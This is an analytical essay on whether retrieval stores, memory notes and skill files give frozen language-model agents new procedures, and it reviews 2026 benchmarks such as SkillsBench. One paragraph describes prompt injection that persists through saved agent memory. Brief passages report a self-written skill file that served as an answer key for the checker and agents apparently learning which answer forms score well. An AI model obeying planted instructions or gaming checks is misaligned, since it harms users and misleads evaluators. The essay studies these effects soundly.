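AI researchers had their own version of Ryle's dispute in the 1970s. Some wanted to store knowledge as statements and have one general program draw conclusions from them. Others wanted to store it as procedures, each written for a particular use. Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU could carry out typed English commands about toy blocks, weighed the two sides in 1975 in *Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy*. A program can store a statement once and use it in several ways. From the statement that no shop in a town opens on Sundays, it can conclude that the town's bakery will be closed on Sunday, or that a shop open on a Sunday must be somewhere else. Procedures are better at capturing which facts to use and when, whereas a general program with thousands of statements may have no good way to tell which to try.

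Winograd also observed that the difference disappears in formal terms. In the programming language LISP, a program is a list of symbols, just like the data it works on. One can regard the interpreter, the program that runs other programs, as the only real program and everything else as its data.

Until something runs it, a procedure in a file is therefore just stored information, like a list of addresses. To run a payroll program, a processor fetches its instructions from memory one at a time and executes them. The processor's circuits fix its response to an instruction such as "add", so it needs no further file. The Tortoise had nothing equivalent to these circuits, so Achilles could fill his notebook without getting the Tortoise to accept the conclusion. The payroll program is also useless on a processor with a different instruction set.

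### Long multiplication for two readers

People who read instructions are in a similar position. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, notes that following an instruction manual already takes a number of skills, such as knowing what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. A written procedure gives an ability only to a reader who can already carry out its steps. The instructions for long multiplication illustrate this:

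1. Write one number above the other.
2. Multiply each digit of the top number, from right to left, by the last digit of the bottom number. Write down the last digit of each result and carry the rest into the next.
3. Do the same with the next digit of the bottom number, starting a new row one place further to the left.
4. When the digits run out, add the rows.

Suppose a reader has never seen this method but knows the single-digit products and can add. She wants to multiply 47 by 36. Six times 7 is 42, so she writes 2 and carries 4. Six times 4 is 24, and the carried 4 makes 28, so her first row is 282. Three times 7 is 21, so she writes 1 and carries 2. Three times 4 is 12, and the carried 2 makes 14, so the second row, moved one place to the left, is 1,410. She adds the rows and gets the correct answer, 1,692. As long as she has the page in front of her, she can now multiply any two numbers,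 including pairs that nobody has ever multiplied, and she gained this skill by reading.

Another reader does not know the single-digit products and gets stuck at six times 7. A table of the products would help him if he can look things up in it, and so would an extra instruction to find six times 7 by starting with 7 and adding 7 five more times. Rewording the four steps would not help. With the extra instruction, he would do 14 additions for this problem, where the other reader recalled four products. If he could not add, another page might explain how to add by counting. Each new page relies on a simpler ability than the last, and a reader who cannot count, or cannot read, gets nothing from any of them.

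The reader who only needs the table is *limited by information*, because text can supply what he is missing. A reader who fails even with all the relevant text at hand is *limited by skill*. The two failures can look the same until someone gives the reader the text and sees whether he succeeds.

Even when the instructions are complete, the result also depends on how reliably the reader follows them. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit products, plus carrying and adding. A reader who gets each product right 99% of the time gets all 100 right only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9% per product, the figure is about 90%.

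Long multiplication also suits written instructions unusually well, because every step is a small operation with one right answer. Instructions for choosing podcast clips would soon include a step such as "pick the exchange that listeners will enjoy most". That is as clear as "multiply the two digits", but only someone who already has an editor's judgment can follow it. An author could try to break it down further, as the extra page did for six times seven, but Ryle pointed out that witty people cannot give anyone the recipe for their jokes. Patel's saxophone pupils inherit notes with the same weakness. "Firm up your lips for the high notes" may be excellent advice, but a pupil who has never held the instrument cannot follow it. A language model that opens a file on how to lay out an invoice, however, can probably already perform every step in it.

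## What retrieval changes in a language model

The agent described earlier, which handles a company's invoices, has a stored note that one supplier, Rossi, "writes dates with the day first." A new invoice from Rossi is dated 05/03/2026 and asks for payment within 30 days, and an employee asks the agent when the payment is due. With the note, the agent reads the date as 5 March and answers 4 April. A model that reads the date the American way gets 3 May and answers 2 June, almost two months late.

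### One question, step by step

Software has to divide the store into pieces before a question arrives. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compared three ways of doing this with records of long conversations. The first, which takes the least computation, keeps the original words and cuts them into pieces of three conversational turns. The second has a language model extract separate facts and decide whether each is new, or updates or repeats an old one. The third has a model summarize each session in one paragraph.

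The software then indexes the pieces. An *embedding model*, a small model built for this purpose, converts each piece into a list of numbers (1,536 in this experiment) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

When the employee asks about the invoice, the embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers too, and the software compares this list with the stored ones. To compute the usual measure, *cosine similarity*, the software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both lists. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squares. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. An older method, keyword matching, scores each piece by the words it shares with the question.

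The software keeps only the best few pieces, five in these experiments. In the most elaborate method Yuan and colleagues tried, the software picked ten candidates by cosine similarity and ten by keywords, and a stronger language model chose the best five.

Rossi's date format is a hard case for both measures. The question is about a payment, so the closest pieces are probably records of earlier payments to Rossi, and the note about dates does not mention payment. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a retrieved record should help with the decision the agent faces, which is different from resembling its query.

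Finally, the software copies the chosen pieces into the context window beside the question, and the model writes its answer. If the note is among them, the model can read 05/03 as 5 March. Everything else it needs comes from its weights, including what an invoice is, how many days March has and how to count forward 30 days.

When Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about ten conversations of about 600 turns each, most failures happened because the system hadn't retrieved the right text. They stored the conversations as original text, extracted information or summaries. Averaged over the three, accuracy was 57.1% with keyword matching, 73.4% with cosine similarity and 77.2% with a combination of the two. Depending on the set-up, the system failed to find enough information for 11% to 46% of the questions, and found relevant information but still answered wrongly for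 only 4% to 8%. Storing the original text worked best except with keyword matching, which suggests that extraction and summaries lose useful detail. The questions asked what people had said, so they mostly tested recall.

### What lasts afterwards

When the session ends, the context window empties. The store may have a new line, such as "Rossi paid on 4 April", but the weights are unchanged. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, write this as θₜ = θ₀, where θ stands for the weights, t for any later session and 0 for the release. They compare the store to a diary, which helps only if its owner opens it at the right moment, whereas a lesson she has absorbed is always available. If the company deletes the store, its agent is back where it was on the first day.

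The agent as a whole has still changed, even though its weights are frozen, because the same question now gets a different answer. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort AI systems into four groups by what carries over: those that carry nothing over, those that adapt only within a session, those that write to an external store, and those that change their own parameters. The invoice agent belongs to the third group. Pacchiardi and colleagues count writing to a store as a form of continual learning and argue that it already undermines the practice of testing a system once, at release.

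Saved notes can also prolong an attack. A web page or email may contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent for one session, and if the agent saves them, they can return in later sessions. Xu and colleagues give the chance that this has happened at least once in N interactions as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance in each interaction. If p is one in a thousand, the chance is about 63% after a thousand interactions. They assume that a planted note then affects every later session, which is too pessimistic if the store returns only five pieces per query or its owner sometimes cleans it out. Still, the store lets an attacker make a lasting change to a frozen model's behavior without altering its weights.

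### What kind of knowledge, and where it is

The claim that stored notes supply only facts merges two separate questions. One is whether a piece of knowledge is a fact or a procedure. The other is whether it is in text or in the weights. All four combinations exist:

| | In text outside the model | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | The note that Rossi writes dates with the day first | Paris is the capital of France |
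| **Procedure** | A skill file with the steps for closing the month's accounts | How to count forward 30 days from a date |

Knowledge can also move between the columns. Fine-tuning a model on the skill file would put at least some of the file's procedure into the weights, and a model that writes out how it solved a problem puts a procedure into text.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that stores handle facts and procedures about equally well. In its test, an agent serves the same simulated person for 25 sessions, using applications for travel, shopping, finance and so on. Some tasks depend on facts about the person, some on a procedure established earlier, and most on both. With one of the systems tested, which stored facts and procedures separately, the agent completed 84.7% of the required work on tasks that needed only facts and 84.5% on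 tasks that needed only procedures. The figure fell to 77.9% where a fact determined which procedure applied or how to carry it out, as when a friend's new diet rules out the usual restaurant order. These scores include partial credit, so they are higher than the rate of complete success.

So step 2 of the safety argument, that retrieval and memory stores supply only facts, is false as it stands. A weaker version may still be true, namely that procedures in text are a poor substitute for procedures in the weights, especially in cases the text does not cover. Xu and colleagues offer a theorem to support it.

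### A theorem about unseen combinations

Xu and colleagues think companies were right to choose retrieval for their products, because people can inspect, correct and delete a store of text. But they object to treating a growing store as growing expertise.

The theorem concerns tasks that combine things the agent has already learned separately. Suppose a hospital's agent has learned about 100 drugs and must predict what happens when a patient takes any two of them together. With k drugs there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 drugs make 4,950 pairs. The store contains the correct outcomes for n of these pairs, and the test picks pairs at random from all 4,950.

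If the store contains the pair, the agent looks up the outcome and is right. If not, the software retrieves some other solved pairs as examples, and the frozen model has to work out the answer from those. Xu and colleagues assume that it gets at most a fraction *a* of such unseen pairs right, however many examples it reads. The fraction covers everything the model can do inside its context window, including long written reasoning. With N for the total number of pairs, the agent's overall accuracy is therefore at most

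n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

The first term covers the pairs in the store and the second covers the rest. Suppose the hospital wants an accuracy of 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate it will tolerate. Setting the expression equal to 1 − δ and solving for n gives the smallest store that could be enough:

n = (1 − δ − a)/(1 − a) × k(k − 1)/2

Suppose there are 100 drugs, which make 4,950 pairs, and the target is 90% accuracy. A model that gets 60% of unseen pairs right needs solved examples for (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75 of the pairs, or about 3,713. A model that gets 85% right needs them for a third of the pairs, or 1,650. A model that gets 90% right meets the target with an empty store, so the theorem sets no lower bound. Otherwise, the bound grows roughly with the square of k, the number of drugs. With 200 drugs, the 60% model would need 14,925 examples.

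Training does not have to cover the pairs one by one if a rule connects them. Xu and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory. Suppose the true rule belongs to a known family of possible rules, and d measures how flexible that family is, meaning roughly how many arbitrary patterns it can fit. Then a suitable learning method reaches an accuracy of 1 − δ, with probability 1 − β, from a number of examples proportional to

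(d × log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ

The number of pairs does not appear. If the family stays simple as k grows, the store's requirement eventually exceeds the learner's by an arbitrarily large factor.

The clearest example is arithmetic with remainders. The concepts are numbers, and the answer for any two is the remainder when their product plus a secret constant c is divided by a prime. Take the prime 101 and let c be 7. For 20 and 31, the product is 620, adding 7 makes 627, and the remainder is 21. A learner who knows the form of the rule can work out from this one example that c is 7, and then answer every other pair. A store without the rule would need thousands of examples, unless the frozen model can find the rule from the ones it retrieves.

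### How much the theorem proves

The theorem depends mostly on that last proviso. The algebra is sound, but assuming that *a* stays below the target means assuming that a frozen model cannot learn the task well enough from what it reads, which is the point in dispute. Xu and colleagues come close to agreeing. They call a later corollary a restatement of the theorem's premises, and they write that the theorem does not apply once the model's accuracy in context reaches the target.

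Xu and colleagues try to show that *a* must be low in some cases. If the outcomes of different pairs are unrelated, examples reveal nothing about unseen pairs, and the model can only guess. Training on the same examples wouldn't help either, so the store would be no worse than training. For pairs that follow a rule, their current proof gives a firm limit on *a* only if the candidate rules disagree on a large enough share of pairs, and only while the model has seen too few examples to tell the rules apart. An earlier version claimed more, and the current one corrects it. Otherwise, they say, someone has to measure *a*.

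The theorem also assumes that the store contains only solved examples. In the arithmetic case, someone could add an instruction to multiply the two numbers, add 7, divide by 101 and keep the remainder. A model that can follow this instruction, or run it as code, gets every pair right, and the bound no longer applies. *T1* (2025), a paper on small language models that use tools, gives a related proof that a model checking whether a sum is correct need not store the table of sums in its weights if it can call a tool that does the addition.

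Part of the rule for drug interactions is ordinary pharmacology. If one drug blocks a liver enzyme that breaks down another, the second drug can build up in the blood. A store could hold that sentence and one line for each drug, listing the enzymes it blocks and those that break it down. These 101 entries would cover interactions of this type for all 4,950 pairs. But *a* would not jump to 1, because the drugs also interact in other ways and the model has to apply the rule reliably. Experiments are needed to measure how much written procedures raise *a* in practice.

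Xu and colleagues reply that in-context learning only activates rules already in the weights from training and cannot create new ones. This is probably their best argument, since it explains why *a* might stay low in a field that the training data barely covered. But a new procedure can consist entirely of familiar steps. The reader who learned long multiplication from a page, for example, already knew her single-digit products. The activation argument is therefore strongest when the model cannot do at least one of the steps.

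The design of language models does not rule out learning new procedures from text either. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that one fixed *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. Their prompt is a program for a simple imaginary machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The machine has seven kinds of instruction, which move left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump if the current cell is 0 or if it is 1, or stop. The transformer writes out the machine's steps one by one until the program stops. It cannot have memorized the answers, because it is finite and there are infinitely many possible programs.

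This is an existence proof. Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand, assumed exact arithmetic and allowed unlimited written steps. Training may not produce anything as dependable, and a real model loses its place in long procedures. Still, the proof removes any general reason to think that fixed weights limit a system to the procedures it had at release, so any such limit has to come from a particular model's weights.

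The half of the theorem about training is also incomplete, because it gives the number of examples needed only up to a constant that Xu and colleagues do not state. For 100 drugs, that constant determines whether training needs fewer examples than a store. Suppose the family of rules has a complexity d of 100, one unit for each drug, and the hospital wants 95% confidence. If the constant is 1, training needs about 2,333 examples, which is fewer than the 3,713 a store needs when *a* is 0.6 but more than the 1,650 it needs when *a* is 0.85. If the constant is 3, training would need about 7,000 examples, more than there are pairs. Training is certain to need fewer examples than a store only when the number of drugs is large enough.

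The formula also describes a suitable learner that knows which family the rule belongs to. In the arithmetic case, that learner already knows the whole rule except for one number, and a frozen model that knew as much would also need only one example. Real networks start with much less. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies small networks that learn from scratch to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a prime p. It proves that early in training, while the network in effect predicts by similarity to its training examples, it cannot do well on new pairs unless it has seen a fixed share of all possible pairs. Later in training, it can learn the general pattern from a number of examples that grows roughly as p^(5/3). For p = 101, leaving out constants again, that is about 2,200 of the 10,201 ordered pairs. A large language model that already knows arithmetic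 should need fewer, but the same knowledge would help a frozen model just as much.

The theorem assumes that the software always finds a stored pair and that the model always copies the answer correctly. The conversation experiments show how far real systems can fall short of this, so a real store might need more examples than the bound requires.

Xu and colleagues have weakened an earlier claim. In the abstract of the April 2026 version, they wrote that retrieval has a lower ceiling than training on new combinations, regardless of the size of the context window. In the current version, they make the result conditional on a measured accuracy and state in the appendix that larger contexts might close the gap. However, they still write in another passage that larger windows raise *a* only "marginally", and in the conclusion they still call agent memory "a lookup table, not a function", although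 they grant elsewhere that a frozen model may carry out an abstract rule that it reads. They also acknowledge that they have not compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing power. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that agents with frozen weights cannot gain skills is probably relying on the April abstract.

### A test in three runs

Whether a model is limited by information or by skill on a given task is something researchers can measure with three runs:

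1. Run the frozen model on the task without the store.
2. Run it again with ideal documents in its context window, meaning every relevant fact and procedure that an expert could have written down before seeing the case.
3. Train the model on the task, then run it on new cases with the same documents available.

If the model succeeds in the first run, it already had what it needed. If it fails there but succeeds with the documents, it lacked information, as the invoice agent did when one line about Rossi's dates corrected its answer. If it fails with the documents but succeeds after training, it lacked skill. Patel's account would predict this result for choosing podcast clips, where even a long guide to the audience's taste may not help until the model has trained on an editor's past choices. A model that fails all three runs may need better training, or the task may be beyond it.

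The documents in the second run have to go straight into the context window, because otherwise a failed search looks like a missing skill. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) separates these failures more finely with three runs. The agent first works normally, then with a perfect search of its own notes, and then with the relevant parts of the original history in its window. Errors that remain in the last run come from how the model uses the text. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) similarly uses a perfect search to separate what a system lost when it wrote its notes from what it failed to find in them.

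In the tasks of Qin and colleagues that required using applications, an agent that received exactly the memories it needed completed 83.9% of sessions. The same agent completed 16.1% with ordinary retrieval by embeddings, 22.4% with Claude Code's own memory system, and 37.9% with a memory manager that Qin and colleagues had specially trained to keep notes. The agent therefore had the skills for about five sessions in six, and most of its failures with ordinary retrieval came from lacking the right text at the right time. A researcher who saw only the result for ordinary retrieval could mistake those failures for a lack of skill.

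The remaining 16% of sessions went wrong even with the right memories. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests whether agents can fill in the settings of software tools from old conversations. It found that as memory systems improve, a growing share of failures comes from information the agent retrieved but did not use, though missing information was still the largest category even for the strong systems. An agent that ignores a note in its context window comes closer to being limited by skill, but better wording or a reminder might fix the problem.

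Ideal documents must not contain the answer. "Pay Rossi on 4 April" would make the second run a test of copying, whereas "Rossi writes dates with the day first" gives the model a fact it still has to apply. The tools, time and number of attempts must also stay the same across the runs. Because training can add facts as well as skills, the documents should stay in the window in the third run, so that any further gain does not come just from learning a missing fact.

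The second run also measures *a*, the quantity that Xu and colleagues had to assume. If the documents are solved pairs and the cases are new pairs, *a* is the model's score for that number of examples, and adding a written rule shows how much the rule raises the score. Success in this run shows that the model can do the task with its weights unchanged. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better document might have broken the task into steps the model could perform.

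## Experiments that give models written procedures

*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) compared how much written methods and relevant facts help models solve problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. If a memory store could supply only facts, the methods would help less. For each problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote one short paragraph of background facts, such as definitions and formulas, and another on how to approach problems of that type. It was told to leave out the answer and any intermediate results. Six weaker models then tried the problems with one of the paragraphs or with neither.

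Averaged over the three subjects, both paragraphs helped all six models, and the method helped each one more than the facts did. The difference was only about one to three percentage points, and the facts helped more in 4 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-5.2 was also given each problem before it wrote the advice. Choosing an approach is a large part of competition mathematics, so a method written without access to the problem would probably help less. Still, the models used procedures in text at least as well as they used facts.

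### A store of 32 million methods

Wu and colleagues then built a store of methods written without reference to the test problems. They started from a public collection of worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Another model split each solution into about ten smaller questions that could come up in other problems, and wrote a method of around 200 words for each. For example, one question taken from a puzzle about museum tickets numbered in an unknown base was how to convert a number from any base to decimal. The store holds about 32 million pairs of question and method.

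The model looks up methods inside its own written reasoning:

1. The software starts the reasoning with a sentence about searching for a similar, more basic problem.
2. The model completes the thought with a short search phrase.
3. An embedding model finds the stored questions closest to that phrase.
4. The software inserts one of the matching methods as a hint, and the model carries on reasoning. It does the same with the other matching methods, in separate attempts.
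5. The software keeps the attempts with the shortest reasoning, on the theory that an unsure model writes more.

One problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model searched for what 17 in base b equals in decimal, and the software retrieved the conversion method, which turns 17 into b + 7 and 97 into 9b + 7. The method doesn't cover the rest of the solution. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 has to divide 56. It must also be more than 16, because b is above 9, so it is 28 or 56. That makes b 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

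Wu and colleagues tested three open models, two with 7 or 8 billion weights and one with 32 billion, on six *benchmarks* (standard sets of test problems). The table shows their results averaged over all the models and benchmarks, with up to eight attempts per problem.

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 |
| Passages from a large document collection | 0.437 |
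| Passages from a Google search | 0.511 |
| The openings of three similar worked solutions | 0.444 |
| A summary of one similar worked solution | 0.451 |
| A general problem-solving template, from either of two collections | 0.463 or 0.468 |
| Nothing, but the software kept the shortest attempts | 0.533 |
| Methods from the store, and the software kept the shortest attempts | 0.580 |

Ordinary documents mostly didn't help. Google passages helped two of the three models a little, and passages from the document collection made all three worse on average. Worked solutions and templates also lowered every model's average, even though they are procedural, so the store's success can't come simply from its holding procedures. Its methods were short, and each answered a small question the model had just generated. When Wu and colleagues kept only one method per solution, or searched with the full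 text of the problem, accuracy fell, but only by one or two percentage points.

Keeping the shortest attempts raised accuracy to 0.533 without any store, which accounts for about two-fifths of the gain over no retrieval. With up to 30 attempts per problem, accuracy was 0.598 with the store, 0.549 with the shortest attempts alone and 0.500 with no retrieval. In their abstract, Wu and colleagues report these differences as relative improvements of 19.5% over no retrieval and 8.9% over the shortest attempts alone.

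The hints seem to have improved the models' use of skills they already had. All three models could solve some problems of every type without help, and a model that can solve any AIME problems was almost certainly trained on examples of base conversion. Wu and colleagues note that the models rarely copied a hint. In one example, the model had to find the size of a school where 834 pupils, two-thirds of the total, take music. The software retrieved a method for dividing decimals, but the model did not use it and multiplied 834 by three halves.

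Another test supports this interpretation. Nvidia had probably trained one small model on a version of the same collection of solutions. For that model, the store added about two percentage points in mathematics over keeping the shortest attempts, and nothing in science or programming. Wu and colleagues stress that the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that the store mostly supplied what a model would have learned from training on those solutions, and that a model without that training got part of the benefit by reading them.

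The test favored the store in one respect, because the store and the benchmarks both consist of mathematics, science and programming problems. The developers of the collection had removed test questions from it, but Wu and colleagues do not claim that the method would work in fields far from the stored solutions. The models are also small, and stronger ones may have less to gain. QwQ-32B, the largest of the reasoning models that received GPT-5.2's paragraphs, gained least from them, and on the competition problems it did slightly worse with either paragraph than without one.

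### Skill files and how agents load them

Companies mostly give their agents procedures in a different form, the *skill file* (the industry calls it a "skill"). A skill file is a folder that must contain a main document called SKILL.md, with instructions for a kind of task, and can also contain programs, templates and reference material. Anthropic published the format in October 2025, and OpenAI's Codex and other programming agents now use it too.

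*SkillJuror* (2026) describes how agents load these folders in stages. The agent starts with only each folder's name and a short description, such as "use when closing the month's accounts". If a task seems to match a description, the agent opens that folder's main document, and it opens the supporting files only when it needs them. A company can therefore keep hundreds of procedures available without filling the context window. The agent also does its own retrieval by reading the descriptions and choosing among them, whereas the invoice agent in the previous section relied on a comparison of embeddings.

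The format spread fast. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skill files in public collections, although the same file can appear in more than one collection. A skill's main document typically contains 4.8 kilobytes of text, perhaps 800 words.

### What expert files add

Li and colleagues built the best-known test of whether these files work. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, from analyzing laboratory data to detecting network intrusions, and most would take a human specialist more than an hour. A program checks each result. Contributors had to write files that apply to a whole class of problems, and automatic checks rejected files that gave away a particular answer. Task instructions never name the file, so the agent has to find it.

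The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on every task, three times with the files and three times without. Expert-written files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. The gain was similar in an earlier version of the benchmark, at 16.2 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skill files, lists that version's pass rates as 24.3% without files and 40.6% with them.

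Every combination improved, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.5 with the agent software OpenHands rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, and GLM 5.1 rose from 32.7% to 58.4%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model in the test, gained only 4.1 points from the same files, which fits the idea that a procedure helps only a reader who can carry out its steps. Gains also varied by field. They were 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, two subjects the models had probably been trained on far more.

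On some tasks, agents almost always failed without the files and usually succeeded with them. The pass rate on an intrusion-detection task rose from zero to 81.5%, averaged over all 18 combinations. On a task that involved replaying how a model server reuses earlier work, it rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. By the three-run test, the agents were limited by information on these tasks, because text and other files were enough for them to succeed with unchanged weights.

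It is harder to tell whether the agents gained a skill. Li and colleagues looked at the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that the useful files specified the right data source and its quirks, the exact output format, or a property that any correct answer must have. A competent newcomer would need much of this information too. Some of the files also included a working program with sensible settings. An agent that runs such a program can do a new kind of job, but the program does the part that the agent could not do. All three runs of each task used the same case, so they could not show whether an agent would succeed on a different case of the same kind.

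With the files, the average pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, though never by more than 7.4 points. In some cases, the file led the agent to use a thorough but heavy method where a simpler one would have worked. In others, it led the agent away from a better approach of its own or towards a tool that it could not repair when something broke. Tasks that came with four or more files gained about half as much as those with fewer. The longest documents brought almost no gain, but only five tasks had documents that long.

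### Steadier work more than new knowledge

*SkillsBench* compares results, while Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, tried to find out how skill files change what agents do during a task. They collected records of agents attempting tasks on three benchmarks of computer work, including *SkillsBench*. From these records they made two aids, a cleaned-up account of the attempts and a skill file that condensed them into instructions. Agents then tried the tasks with one of the aids or with neither.

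The success rate was 59.1% without help, 55.9% with the accounts and 61.9% with the skill files. The skill files beat no help by less than three points. They beat the accounts by about six points, with a plausible range from under one to 11. The accounts probably did worse because they preserved dead ends and irrelevant detail. Agents using them ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, compared with 4.4% for agents using the skill files.

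Jiang and colleagues matched 528 sets of runs, each with one run of every type, and had a language model judge how the skill file had affected each run that used one. The judge decided that the file had steadied the procedure in 65.7% of cases, by giving the agent a usable order of steps, a checklist or a way to check its work. It decided that the file had supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5%. The full collection contains 8,135 records, but the two percentages describe only the matched runs with skill files. A human checked the researchers' catalog of ways runs succeed or fail, but the checks the researchers describe did not cover the judge's decisions about why a file had helped.

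The changes in error rates fit the judge's account. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without help to 0.2% with skill files, and outputs in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Mistakes in the underlying algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. In 10% of the runs with a skill file, the main problem was that the agent misapplied or ignored the file.

The low figure for added knowledge partly reflects how the researchers made the files. They condensed them from agents' own attempts, so the files could hardly contain much that such agents could not find out for themselves, whereas an expert's file on detecting intrusions could. The results still show that procedures in text affect what an agent does, which counts against the claim that stores supply only facts. They also show that files can make an existing skill more reliable, since agents gained most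 from files about things that similar agents had already managed to do. On one benchmark, Codex passed 59.4% of the tasks without help, 75.5% with files made from attempts that had all succeeded, and 51.6% with files made from attempts that had all failed.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of files an agent had to choose from. As the pool grew from 5 to 100, the share of opened files that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the average success rate rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%. The agents opened many files, usually including the right ones, and files written for related tasks may also have helped. Or the success rate may have held steady because the files contributed little at any pool size.

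### Procedures that agents write for themselves

An agent that depends on experts for its procedures can't add to its abilities on its own. The safety argument is mostly about agents that write their own notes, and the results for those agents are much weaker.

In the early *SkillsBench* results, agents scored 1.3 points lower with self-written skill files than with none. The gap is larger in the current version, in which Li and colleagues had one agent write skill files for a task without solving it, then gave only those files to a fresh agent. Compared with having no files, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 8.1 points lower, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 11.3 points lower, and Gemini CLI, Google's equivalent, scored 11.5 points lower.

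These agents wrote from general knowledge because their instructions prohibited them from doing the task first. A file written this way mostly repeats what the weights already contain, including any mistakes. One file for measuring a scanned object gave the units of the coordinates as millimeters, and the agents that followed it got a mass a thousand times too small or too large. (The benchmark's maintainers later accepted the millimeter reading as well.) More often the files had no effect. In 10 of the 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never looked at them. In some of the Claude Code runs, writing the file took effort away from the task. The clearest success was effectively an answer key, a file that listed the exact items the checking program would inspect.

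In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested model-written instruction files on new cases. They collected 20 tasks that an agent usually failed without instructions but could do with a human-written file, and made about five versions of each task by changing the input data or the wording. A model wrote a file from one version, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used it on all the versions.

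Without a file, the agent passed 10.2% of the cases. With human-written files it passed 74.5%. With model-written files it averaged 27% to 31%, depending on how the model produced them, and the best combination reached 38.8%. Zhong and colleagues picked the tasks to show a gap, so the size of the gap is not typical. But with the human-written files, a frozen model reliably succeeded on several versions of jobs it had usually failed, which comes close to a new skill as defined here. A third of the human-written files included programs, while almost all of the model-written files contained only instructions.

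The self-written files left out too much of what the task required, but they had not simply recorded an answer, since they worked about as well on new versions of the task as on the one they came from. They also tripled the agent's success rate, whereas the self-written files in *SkillsBench* lowered it. This is probably because an agent that almost always fails has little to lose from a mediocre file, while the agents in *SkillsBench* passed between 36% and 47% of tasks without one. When a model revised a file by reviewing its own attempts, accuracy on office tasks rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. When a teacher with access to the human-written file answered the model's questions, accuracy on those tasks kept rising over four rounds. Averaged over all tasks and models, though, the version with a teacher was no better than the others.

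These experiments give an agent little to learn from, but *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields, arranged from easy to hard so that later tasks could draw on earlier ones. After every task the agent received feedback and could add to or revise its skill files. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, agents did better this way than when they started each task fresh, counting only tasks where both set-ups produced a valid answer.

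Most of the improvement came from keeping earlier tasks and feedback in context, rather than from the files. For two of the models and three of the fields, Guan and colleagues also tested agents that kept this context but could not write skill files. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.469 for agents that started fresh each time, 0.585 for agents that kept the context and 0.582 for agents that also kept files. Agents with files did slightly better on tasks with one exact answer, and agents with only the context did better on open-ended ones. The agents may have learned partly what form of answer scored well. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on questions with an exact answer, a jump that seems too large to come from medical skill alone.

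Files last after the session ends, an advantage this comparison doesn't show, so matching the full context with a much smaller store is a respectable result. But the agent has to write files worth keeping. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, wrote more files than GPT-5.3-Codex but reused them less, apparently because it wrote a narrow file for each task and seldom merged them.

Another approach stores cases instead of lessons. In *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents*, Bi, Hu and Nasir (2025) had web-browsing agents record what they did in each situation and what happened. When an agent met a similar situation, the software retrieved those records to guide its action. The agents completed more tasks, more consistently and at lower cost, with several models. This method resembles Logan's account of human skill as a store of past cases. As that account would predict,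 the evidence is thinner for new tasks. Bi and colleagues call the improvement on unseen tasks on similar websites "preliminary".

Deciding what to write down also seems to be a separate skill. With the note manager that Qin and colleagues trained, an agent completed far more sessions than the same agent did with Claude Code's own memory. A system with a note-taking model trained this way can collect useful procedures much faster, even if the model that uses them stays frozen.

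### Having instructions and carrying them out

Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Think with Skills*, compare an agent with a skill file to a medical student who has memorized the symptoms of many diseases and the steps of many operations but still needs clinical training before treating patients. They argue that an expert's skill file leaves out a lot. It may not state the conditions for each step, it describes the general case rather than the files and tools at hand, and a task may need several skill files whose authors never planned for them to work together.

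One experiment ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model of moderate size, on *SkillsBench* with the experts' files available every time. Used in the ordinary way, the model passed 35% of the tasks. A prompt then told it to turn the files into a *pseudocode* plan before acting. Pseudocode is laid out like a computer program but meant for a reader. The plan had to number the steps, give each step's inputs and outputs, and state how to check the result. With this prompt and no change to the weights, the model passed 45%.

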